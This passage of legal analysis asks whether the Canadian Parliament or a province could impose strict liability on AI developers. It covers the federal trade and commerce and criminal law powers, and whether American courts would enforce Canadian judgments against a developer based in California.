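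Parliament would find it harder than a province to make AI developers liable regardless of care. Its liability rules for reactors and major pipelines rest on federal power over those industries, and the constitution gives it no such power over AI. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a federal right to sue over dishonest business practices because it was not part of a wider federal scheme. In *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989), it upheld a right to sue over anti-competitive conduct because that right was part of a national system of competition law. A stand-alone federal compensation rule for AI would therefore be vulnerable, but Parliament could probably impose liability regardless of care as part of a national safety scheme for frontier models. It might argue that one lenient province could endanger all the others.

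Parliament could more easily use its criminal law power to create an absolute liability offence punishable by fines, but those fines would be hard to collect from a developer with no Canadian assets. American courts will generally enforce a foreign judgment that compensates an injured person, but not one that imposes a fine or penalty. A judgment under a provincial compensation law might therefore be enforceable against a Californian developer when a federal fine would not be.
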